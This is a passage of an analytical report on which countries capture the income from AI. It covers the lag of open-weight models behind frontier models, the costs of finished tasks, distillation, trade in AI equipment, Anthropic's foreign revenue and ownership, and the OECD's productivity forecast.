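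The loss would apply only to exports. Americans buy most of their country's education, financial services and entertainment, and they would benefit from lower prices. Some of the exports are also hard to replace with an AI model. For example, foreign students at American universities pay for the degree and the contacts as well as the teaching. So this effect seems more likely to reduce America's net gain from AI than to turn it into a loss. American Affairs gives no estimate, and it says the opposite could also happen, with the first country to automate most work securing permanent economic supremacy.

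### Which countries are well placed

The Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States and China to be among the winners but not necessarily the largest ones, because a country can adopt AI quickly without developing it. Its assessment comes to roughly this:

| Countries | Main advantages | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Best models, capital, chip design, cloud services | Chinese minerals, shortages of power and skilled builders, public opposition |
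| China | State support, electricity, skilled workers, data | Too few advanced chips |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan | Steps in chip-making that others can't quickly replace | Dependence on stable trade |
| Gulf states | Land, energy and money for data centres | War and blocked shipping routes |
| Europe | Uses in robotics, healthcare and industry | Slow and uneven adoption |
| India | Skilled workers, data, public digital systems | Few data centres, weak power grid |

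Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States came 24th. These rankings support the claim that a country can use frontier AI widely without building it. They are much weaker evidence about income, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes also counts as a user. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 percent said they used AI significantly, and 27 percent didn't use it at all. The firms' most common explanation was a lack of AI skills, which fits Garicano and Saa-Requejo's thesis about organisation.

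The poorest countries have few of the inputs that make AI valuable. The Council on Foreign Relations cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 17 percent of the world's people but 77 percent of the capacity in shared commercial data centres, while low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of that capacity. Even if Davidson's two steps are right, the gains would go mostly to countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea.

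### Where the argument could fail

All of this assumes that foreign firms can buy good AI at the same time as American ones. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* predicts that American workers will be best placed to benefit, because their government ultimately oversees which customers the developers serve. Leicht, who expects access to be restricted, argues in Reed's summary that countries without their own frontier models will by default get the economic disruption and little of the value. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that having the newest model matters less than reorganising around an adequate one. Their reply is convincing if the best model available to foreign firms is only months behind, but much less so if the gap grows to years.

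AI could also replace the complementary inputs. If an American system could design machine tools, find the suppliers and run a factory of robots, the German firm's knowledge would no longer be scarce, and the system's owner could enter the market without it. AI would probably replace expert knowledge first, because it already does some of that work, whereas factories, land and power stations take years to build. Many of these physical assets are outside the United States, so their owners might do well for a long time. But robots that can build factories would eventually make factories cheap too. Nordhaus's data come from a period in which no technology could do this, so they are a poor guide to what would follow. The possibility that AI replaces these inputs is the most serious objection to the view, and it explains how Davidson can believe in the two steps and still expect American dominance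 by default.

If only one developer survived, s could rise without any such leap in capability, because a sole supplier could raise the German firm's fee from 30 euros towards 100. At 90 euros, the suppliers would keep 72 of the 82 euros of surplus, and by Davidson's logic the United States would get about 91 percent of the gains even with a quarter of the complementary inputs. Catalini thinks this unlikely, because models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. He points to the Pennsylvania Railroad, once the largest freight carrier in the world. When its affiliate moved into oil refining in the 1870s, Standard Oil moved its freight to other railways, and the affiliate soon had to sell out to Standard Oil. AI developers are now moving into finance, law and healthcare, where they compete with their own customers, and Catalini expects those customers to respond by using more open-weight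 models.

The railway story depends on Standard Oil having other railways to use. In a leaked 2023 presentation to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. American Affairs treats this as a warning about monopoly, but the prediction was about more than one company, and those companies could still compete on price even if no others could join them. Catalini thinks competition is most likely to disappear through regulation, because only the biggest developers could afford to comply with very strict rules, and a limit on the capabilities of open models would remove the cheapest alternative.

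American companies could also buy the factories and leave them where they are. The gains would still count in German GDP, but the profits would belong to Americans, as in Wossnig's simulation of a foreign AI owner that reinvests its rent. How much a country loses depends on the sale price. Suppose a machine-tool maker earns 10 million euros a year, investors value it at ten times its profit, and AI will raise that profit to 17 million. If the German owners sell for 170 million, they receive the whole 70 million euro gain from AI in advance. If they sell for 100 million because they don't yet see what AI will do for the business, the American buyer gets that gain.

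## How far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives

A customer will pay extra for a frontier model only up to the value it adds over the next best option, and a country will make concessions to keep access only up to the same limit. Much of the disagreement between the four views is therefore about the size of this added value, the frontier premium.

The next best option depends on whether a buyer is negotiating a price or has lost access to American models. The German machine-tool maker can negotiate by threatening to switch to another American developer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. That competition limits prices, but it wouldn't help Germany if the US government ordered all three companies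 to stop serving the country. Germany would then need Chinese models, or open-weight models from any country, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

### Three months or eight

The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag by how much earlier a closed model on public sale first did as well on a general index. Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, lagged by 177 days.

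The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so measuring the lag at release understates how far behind open models usually are. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Others have made similar comparisons, including Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software) in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the longest lag when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

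| Source | What the models had to do | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | A mix of general tests | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | A mix of general tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Long tasks, mostly in software | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Follow furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months |
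| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four, while AISI's estimate for cyberattacks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the first reliable agent. But by then the leading developers had released better models.

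A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's previous model scored 32.2 percent on a British and American government test, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

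2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

If the closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the open one can do tasks of about 7 hours. If progress sped up until task length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean that the open model could do tasks of only about 2.6 hours when the closed model could do 12-hour tasks, which are 4.6 times as long. So if AI begins to accelerate its own development, the premium could rise even if open models never fall further behind in months.

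### Why developers' own tests show a smaller lag

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, instead of CAISI's eight. CAISI's method treats models like students and benchmark questions like exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model (θ) and the difficulty of each question (δ) together. The chance that a model solves a question is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

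CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, partly because both had nearly perfect scores. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer that reports mostly tests like the mathematics competitions can truthfully show that its model is almost level with the best.

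Developers can also train for public tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark. Private tests make this harder. An outside tester can still underrate an open model by running it badly, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results. CAISI is part of a government that wants to sell American AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores.

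Even a single index leaves a lot of room for error. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it was slightly behind GPT-5, then eight months old. At the top it was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, then about six weeks old. (Some of this uncertainty affects all recent models alike, so the comparison is probably better than the range suggests.)

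Records of actual use favour the closed models more than public benchmarks do. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th on Agent Arena, based on more than 17,500 sessions with Kimi, according to a report by 问舟 (2026) on the release of the model's weights. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real work sessions, such as whether users confirm that a task is done, complain or have to correct the model. Cloutier and colleagues also prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the older Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests.

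The shorter estimates therefore probably understate the premium for difficult work. They may be about right for the German firm's quotations, which are closer to routine work.

### The price of a finished task

In May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compared a popular Chinese model at $1.15 per million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25, about 22 times as much. But by October the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cost $10 according to Willison, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

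The ratio fell from 22 to 2 mainly because the second comparison is between the best open model and one of the best closed ones. Much cheaper models still exist. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, estimates that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. But a Chinese developer with a nearly frontier model now charges nearly frontier prices. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in list prices for open models. When the alternatives cost more, American developers can charge more, even if their technical lead stays the same.

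Token prices are also a poor guide to what work costs. DeepSeek V4 Pro charged 23 percent less per output token than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, but more than twice as much for new input. When CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test. Models also use different numbers of tokens, and a buyer has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results:

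cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt + checking per attempt) / share of attempts that succeed

Here "tokens" means what the tokens cost. Suppose the German firm wants a complicated quotation and tries again whenever the model fails. These are invented figures, apart from the two token prices:

| | Open model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $20 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 300,000 | 200,000 |
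| Token cost per attempt | $3 | $4 |
| Attempts that succeed | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per finished task, if checking is free | $5.00 | $4.44 |
| Cost per finished task, if checking costs $10 | $21.67 | $15.56 |

The frontier model costs the firm less overall, even at twice the open model's price per token. If checking is free, the frontier developer could charge up to $22.50 per million tokens before the firm switched to the open model. If each check costs $10, it could charge about $47 per million, because every failure of the open model also wastes an engineer's time. On routine work, where both models nearly always succeed with the same number of tokens, it could charge only $10 per million.

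According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. A frontier developer can therefore charge a high price for any one task for only a few months. With a lag this short, its share of the gains could shrink much faster than the fifth a year that Nordhaus estimated. To maintain its income, the developer has to keep finding tasks that only its model can do.

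### What users lose by switching

Running an open model yourself is much harder than switching between hosted models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a company needs at least eight Nvidia B200 chips just to hold the model in memory. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about their difficulties with open models, 27 percent of developers cited the cost of infrastructure, 26 percent cited security, privacy or compliance, and only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

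A company can avoid most of this work by renting an open model from a hosting firm. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such firm, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. But a German company that rents from an American host could still lose access if the US government restricted hosting as well.

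Some users would lose quality too. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points higher than Kimi K3, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage for a firm that checks everything anyway. The gap was much larger on a test of finding several facts in a very long document, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 percent.

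Some Chinese developers also withhold their weights. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service, and Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. A hosted Chinese model still competes with American ones on price, but it gives a buying country less security than published weights would, because Alibaba or the Chinese government could cut off access. Baidu, by contrast, began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1.

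### Who earns the premium

If frontier models carried a large and lasting premium, one would expect their developers to be very profitable. So far they aren't:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | As % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted operating) | −109% |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026, forecast | $10.9 billion | $0.56 billion (operating) | 5% |
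| Nvidia | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion (net) | 56% |
| TSMC | Third quarter of 2025 | $33 billion | $15 billion (net) | 46% |

The OpenAI figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and the Anthropic forecast comes from Garicano and Saa-Requejo. Anthropic expected to return to losses later in the year, but its adjusted operating margin rose to 11 percent in the third quarter. The companies measure profit differently, but not differently enough to explain such a wide gap.

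These accounts don't prove that the premium is small. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) attributes AI companies' losses mainly to research costs, so a developer may earn a lot from its current model and spend all of it on the next one.

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month more than it costs to run, until open models catch up. The developer loses $3 billion if its lead lasts three months and makes $2 billion if it lasts eight. The difference between Raschka's estimate and CAISI's could therefore determine whether developing a frontier model is profitable.

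Nvidia doesn't have this problem, since open models run on its chips too. If the premium on American models disappeared, political leverage would depend mostly on hardware.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is one reason a lead may not last. The developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one many questions and tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can give the weaker model some of the stronger one's skills without the research that first produced them.

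The data needed to distil a model can be very cheap. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, those 100 billion would cost at most $2.5 million. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.

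Ho thinks distillation could reduce the computing power needed for broad, near-frontier ability several times over. He doubts this makes up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing that many Chinese and open-model developers face. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, combined.

Small models trained on a larger model's outputs also fail to match much of its ability, especially outside narrow skills. R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and 72 percent on a science test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 84 percent on the mathematics test but only 34 percent on the science test.

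It is hard to tell how much Chinese models owe to distillation. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that it shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to a near-frontier one. Interconnects attributes most of Kimi K3's strength to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design, and little to distillation. If Interconnects is right, American developers could prevent all copying of their models and still face a strong rival.

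Developers have several defences against distillation. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since the first, o1, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Companies can also look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. Leicht reports that many employees of frontier developers think better usage rules and monitoring could solve the problem. If they are wrong, developers will probably tighten access, which would push rejected customers towards the open models that the restrictions were meant to weaken.

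### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Britain tried to protect a technological lead by law for nearly seventy years. Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen in 1774 and extended the ban to machines, models and plans in 1781. Britain also barred skilled workers from emigrating. Parliament lifted that restriction in 1824, began to license some machinery exports in 1825 and ended the ban on textile machinery exports in 1843.

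The technology leaked long before that. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. By the mid-1780s, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a similar mill, also named Cromford, near Düsseldorf. In 1789, Samuel Slater, who had trained with Arkwright's former partner, left for the United States without telling anyone his trade. He rebuilt the machines largely from memory, and his mill in Rhode Island was spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Francis Cabot Lowell studied British mills on a long visit and had a working power loom in Massachusetts by 1814. Others smuggled machines out in pieces.

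The first successful copies took between one and two decades, compared with a few months for AI models. Nobody knows how much of that delay the ban caused, because the machines were hard to build even for people who knew how they worked. Even after the copies appeared, Britain remained the leading exporter of cotton goods for the rest of the nineteenth century, helped by its experienced workers, specialised suppliers and large mills. A country that downloads a good model may likewise lack the chips, data centres and engineers to compete with American services.

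The ban also divided British industry. Textile manufacturers wanted to keep the best equipment from foreign rivals, while machine makers wanted the foreign orders. American chip companies and model developers have similarly conflicting interests over sales to China.

### Signs of a rising or falling premium

A longer lag on private tests and in real use would be the clearest sign of a rising premium, especially if the lag remained long even after new open models were released. Differences in computing power may lengthen it. Epoch AI's Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips and American companies are building enormous data centres. He quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as acknowledging that the gap may be widening.

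Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds a possible technical cause: closed developers may learn to train their models directly on user feedback. A company that only publishes weights would find this hard to copy because it doesn't see how people use them. But the article also predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work. If they also began to win long tasks that people don't supervise closely, the premium would be falling where it is now highest.

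Price increases are harder to interpret. If American developers raised the price of a finished task and kept their customers while open models stayed cheap, that would suggest a rising premium. If Chinese developers raised their prices at the same time, the cause might be a shortage of chips. Developers' profits after research costs would help distinguish these explanations, because a chip shortage mostly enriches the companies that sell or own chips.

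The premium could also jump without any change in technology. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, the best downloadable model would be Amazon's Ergo. On Raschka's measure, the lag would soon double from three months to six. Countries could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month.

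## Where the income from AI goes, measured and forecast

If foreigners pay a premium for American AI, the money should appear in what American companies earn abroad. For Anthropic, at least, income from abroad is still small, and the United States has spent far more importing equipment for its data centres.

### What foreign customers pay

About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts total revenue that year at $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion. Sacra estimates that by the end of October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year. If the foreign share was still a third, foreign customers were paying about $27 billion a year, or 3 cents for every $100 of output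 in the rest of the world.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output but provided two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue. Relative to the size of its economy, it spent six times as much on Claude as the rest of the world did. Excluding China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, the ratio is still more than four.

Davidson's two-step argument that most gains will go to countries that use AI puts the American share of the complementary inputs at 25 or 40 percent. If spending on Claude is a rough guide to who benefits from using it, the American share in 2025 was closer to 67 percent. The United States would then have received 70 percent of the gains even if AI suppliers kept only a tenth of the surplus.

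That is probably too high for the long run, since other countries may be slower to start. Some foreign use also counts as American revenue. If an American company builds a coding tool on Claude and sells it to German programmers, Anthropic's customer is American even though many of the users are German. 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

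AI users, by contrast, are mostly outside the United States. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude was outside the country. In *OpenAI's International Conundrum*, Muppidi cites an estimate that nearly 90 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users at the time were outside the United States and Canada.

Most of these people pay nothing. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* also explains why advertising may not change this much. The social network Pinterest earns an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. If OpenAI earned the same from advertising, the 90 percent of its users who live abroad would bring in about a fifth of the advertising revenue. When someone in Brazil uses ChatGPT for free, OpenAI pays for the computing.

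Most of the revenue from abroad goes to expenses rather than profit. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $104 for every $100 of revenue, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure. Amazon and Google also sell Claude through their cloud services. In 2025 they accounted for 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue this way, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales.

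Much of the money therefore moves from one American company to another. This will continue for years, because Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, by Rijo's count. Most of a German customer's payment stays in the United States until someone spends it on equipment from abroad.

### What the United States pays for equipment

Waugh (2026) measured these purchases in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. He used a language model to rate more than 18,000 product codes in American trade data for relevance to building and running AI infrastructure. It rated 645 of them highly, including codes for processors, cooling equipment and refined copper. A study of computer chips alone would miss the last two. Waugh got similar results when he changed the model's instructions and when he used a cruder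 method without a language model.

AI-related products made up 23 percent of American goods imports in 2025. Their value had risen 73 percent since 2023, while that of other imported goods had risen 3 percent. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that AI-related products made up 15 percent of goods imports in 2023, and that computing hardware such as processors and memory accounts for roughly half of AI-related imports.

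American exports of AI-related goods also grew, by 35 percent, but imports grew much more. Waugh estimated that if AI-related imports and exports had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023, the goods deficit in 2025 would have been about $200 billion smaller (Fortune, 2026). *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) gives the difference as 16 percent.

This is an accounting exercise, so it doesn't predict what Americans would have done without the AI boom. Investors might have put some of the money into other projects that also needed imports. Tariffs also favoured AI equipment. Waugh calculates that the effective tariff was 4.5 percent on AI-related goods and 12.1 percent on other goods, mainly because exemptions covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports.

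Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of these imports, while China supplies less than a tenth. Mexico's share is a poor measure of what Mexico earns. Waugh believes that some goods cross the border several times during production, and a server from a Mexican factory may contain Taiwanese chips, in which case part of the payment goes to Taiwan.

Official data on a wider group of products show a similar dependence on imports. The U.S. trade deficit in advanced technology products reached a record $414.6 billion in 2025, according to México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026). Information and communications products accounted for more than 75 percent of the deficit, and electronics, which includes separate components, for only 3 percent, so the United States mostly buys this technology as finished equipment.

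American developers with Anthropic's mix of customers would need total revenue of $600 billion a year to earn $200 billion from foreign sales of AI services. Anthropic is currently earning revenue at a rate of $80 billion a year. So far, the United States has probably sent more money abroad for AI equipment than its developers have earned from foreign users. This comparison leaves out much American income, including cloud companies' foreign earnings and Nvidia's profit on chips shipped directly from Taiwan to data centres in Europe.

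A deficit caused by buying equipment is also not a loss. Suppose an American company imports servers for $100 million, uses them for five years and needs a return of 8 percent. The servers have to earn about $25 million a year after running costs. If they earn $35 million, the company gains an extra $10 million a year, some of which may come from foreign customers. The trade statistics record the whole $100 million in the first year and the foreign fees later, as exports of services. Buying the servers doesn't reduce American GDP either, because it adds as much to investment as to imports.

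The deficit shows that the United States still has to share the gains from AI. Part of the $100 million pays for Taiwanese and Mexican labour and materials, and part is profit for those countries' manufacturers.

### Where the profit appears

Statistics on exports of digital services are an imperfect guide to American income from AI, because a multinational company can record the same sale in any of several countries.

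Suppose the German machine-tool maker pays its 30 euros to the Irish subsidiary of an American developer, which makes a profit of 3 euros on the sale. If the subsidiary owns the rights to the model, the profit counts in Irish GDP. At a tax rate of 15 percent, Ireland collects 45 cents, and the other 2.55 euros enter the American accounts as income from a foreign investment. If the parent company in California owns the rights, the subsidiary pays it a royalty. The United States then records a services export and, at a tax rate of 25 percent, collects 75 cents.

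| Who owns the rights to the model | Profit in Irish GDP | Profit in American GDP | Profit in American GNI | Tax for Ireland | Tax for the United States | Tax for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish subsidiary | €3 | 0 | €2.55 | €0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| American parent | 0 | €3 | €3 | 0 | €0.75 | 0 |

American exports could therefore rise because a company moved its software rights home, even if foreigners bought no more AI than before. Germany gets no tax on the developer's profit in either case, which helps explain why some governments want to tax digital companies' sales instead.

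International statistics also under-report trade in services. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a forecast for the OECD, adjusts some of its results for this by accounting for foreign multinationals and their intangible assets, such as software. The adjustment raises the gains from foreign AI in only a few countries, and only moderately.

For now, Anthropic has little profit to tax anywhere. Its operating loss was more than $8 billion in 2025 and $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and companies can usually use past losses to reduce later tax bills. Its employees are a better source of tax revenue. Rijo reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 staff and recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026, an average of more than $400,000 each. Most of the tax on that pay presumably goes to the United States.

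### Foreign owners

Some of the profit from American AI belongs to foreigners. Fortune (2026) lists the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's investors. Sacra names GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, as a leader of Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

These investments have done very well. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, when GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in a funding round. By May 2026 its valuation had reached $965 billion. Some of that increase was new money from investors, but a $1 billion stake bought in September would still have been worth about $4.5 billion in May if the company issued no shares outside its funding rounds.

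The effect on the flow of income between countries is easy to estimate:

net American income from foreigners = P × (f − h)

P is the company's profit, f is the share of it that comes from foreign customers, and h is the share of the company that foreigners own. Suppose Anthropic eventually makes $120 billion a year after tax, with a third of it from foreign customers. If foreigners own a fifth of the company, $40 billion comes in from abroad and $24 billion goes out to foreign shareholders, leaving a net $16 billion. If they own a third, the two flows cancel out.

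Foreign shareholders, however, had to pay for the shares that brought them that $24 billion. Someone who buys after investors have priced in the future profit gets only an ordinary return. The large gains go to people who owned shares before the price rose, and most of Anthropic's early investors were American. In one quarter in early 2026, Amazon earned more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its advertising business.

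The countries that own shares may also differ from those that need protection. Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have large state funds that can buy into a private company, but a call-centre worker in the Philippines whose wages fall gets no benefit from those funds.

### What the share price implies

A share price contains a forecast of profit, though not a very precise one. If profit grows at a constant rate forever, a company's value is:

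value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Sacra puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion. If investors require an 8 percent return and expect no growth, that value implies a profit of $120 billion a year, one and a half times Anthropic's present revenue. If they instead expect profit to grow by 4 percent a year, it implies a profit of $60 billion next year.

Investors expect Anthropic to become far more profitable, but not to capture a large share of the world's income. A third of $120 billion is $40 billion, or about 0.04 percent of output outside the United States. To take 1 percent of that output as profit, American AI suppliers would need to earn about $900 billion a year from foreigners. Capitalized at 8 percent, that income would be worth more than $11 trillion, over seven times the value of Anthropic.

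But a price is an average over many possible futures. Investors would also pay $1.5 trillion for a one-in-ten chance of earning $1.2 trillion a year and a nine-in-ten chance of earning nothing. Anthropic's share price is therefore compatible with a small chance of the dominance that Davidson describes. It also doesn't distinguish AI's value to its users from the developer's power to charge for it. Filippucci and colleagues give this as a reason to keep company valuations separate from productivity forecasts.

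### The OECD's forecast

Filippucci and colleagues estimate how much AI will add to income per person in OECD and G20 countries over the next ten years. They start with the gain in each sector of each country:

productivity gain = gain per task × exposure to AI × increase in adoption

The assumed gain per task is 30 percent, based on experiments in which people did the same work with and without AI. The measured gains ranged from 14 percent in customer service to 56 percent in coding. Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks that AI can speed up considerably. Adoption is the share of firms that use AI in their core business.

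Suppose half the tasks in a country's financial sector are exposed, and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points in ten years. Productivity in that sector then rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent. If adoption rises by only 10 points, the gain is 1.5 percent.

The three main scenarios differ mostly in how fast AI spreads:

| Scenario | AI spreads about as fast as | What AI can do | Extra growth in income per person, OECD countries |
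|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.03 to 0.4 points a year |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | Expanded capabilities | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year |
| Fast | Mobile phones | Expanded capabilities | 0.2 to 1.2 points a year |

The United States is near the top of the range in every scenario, along with Switzerland and Luxembourg. Their economies contain a lot of finance, computing and other knowledge-intensive services, where current AI helps most. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom, gaining 0.03 to 0.2 points. Outside the OECD, China and India gain between 0.4 and 1 point if their firms adopt AI quickly, while Indonesia and South Africa gain at most 0.25.

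How widely a country adopts AI affects its productivity gains more than its mix of industries does. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the countries that benefit least would gain about 0.7 percentage points of labour productivity a year instead of about 0.1. This supports the view that income from AI depends on using it well.

A country can also gain when other countries use AI, because their goods become cheaper to import. The OECD model follows these price changes through 45 sectors and 76 countries. In Latin America and in Central and Eastern Europe, cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain.

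But foreign AI can also lower the price of what a country sells. Suppose a country that doesn't use AI exports 100 billion euros of goods and services a year and imports the same amount. If its imports become 5 percent cheaper, it saves 5 billion euros. If competition also forces its export prices down by 4 percent, it loses 4 billion of that. Filippucci and colleagues tested this for each country in turn, assuming all the others adopted AI, and found that the country without AI gained only moderately. The pressure on prices is strongest for countries that export knowledge-intensive services.

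Importing from advanced users of AI may also help firms learn to use it. When Filippucci and colleagues assume learning effects considerably larger than earlier research on innovation found, productivity gains triple in some Latin American countries and rise by 30 to 40 percent in several Central and Eastern European ones. Elsewhere the extra gains are generally small.

### What the forecast leaves out

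In the OECD model, firms become more productive without paying a developer, a data centre or a chip company, so nobody earns rent from AI. Filippucci and colleagues defend this by arguing that competition among developers should pass most gains on to users, unless a strong and lasting monopoly emerges. That may be right for the German firm's routine quotations. But because the model leaves out AI suppliers, its forecast provides no evidence about whether American suppliers can charge high prices.

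Leaving out suppliers also lowers the forecast for some countries other than the United States. Mexico supplies about a quarter of America's AI-related imports, but the model includes only Mexico's gains from its own firms' use of AI and from cheaper imports.

The forecast also assumes that everyone who loses a job to AI finds another, so it can't show what idle workers would cost a country or the losses in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

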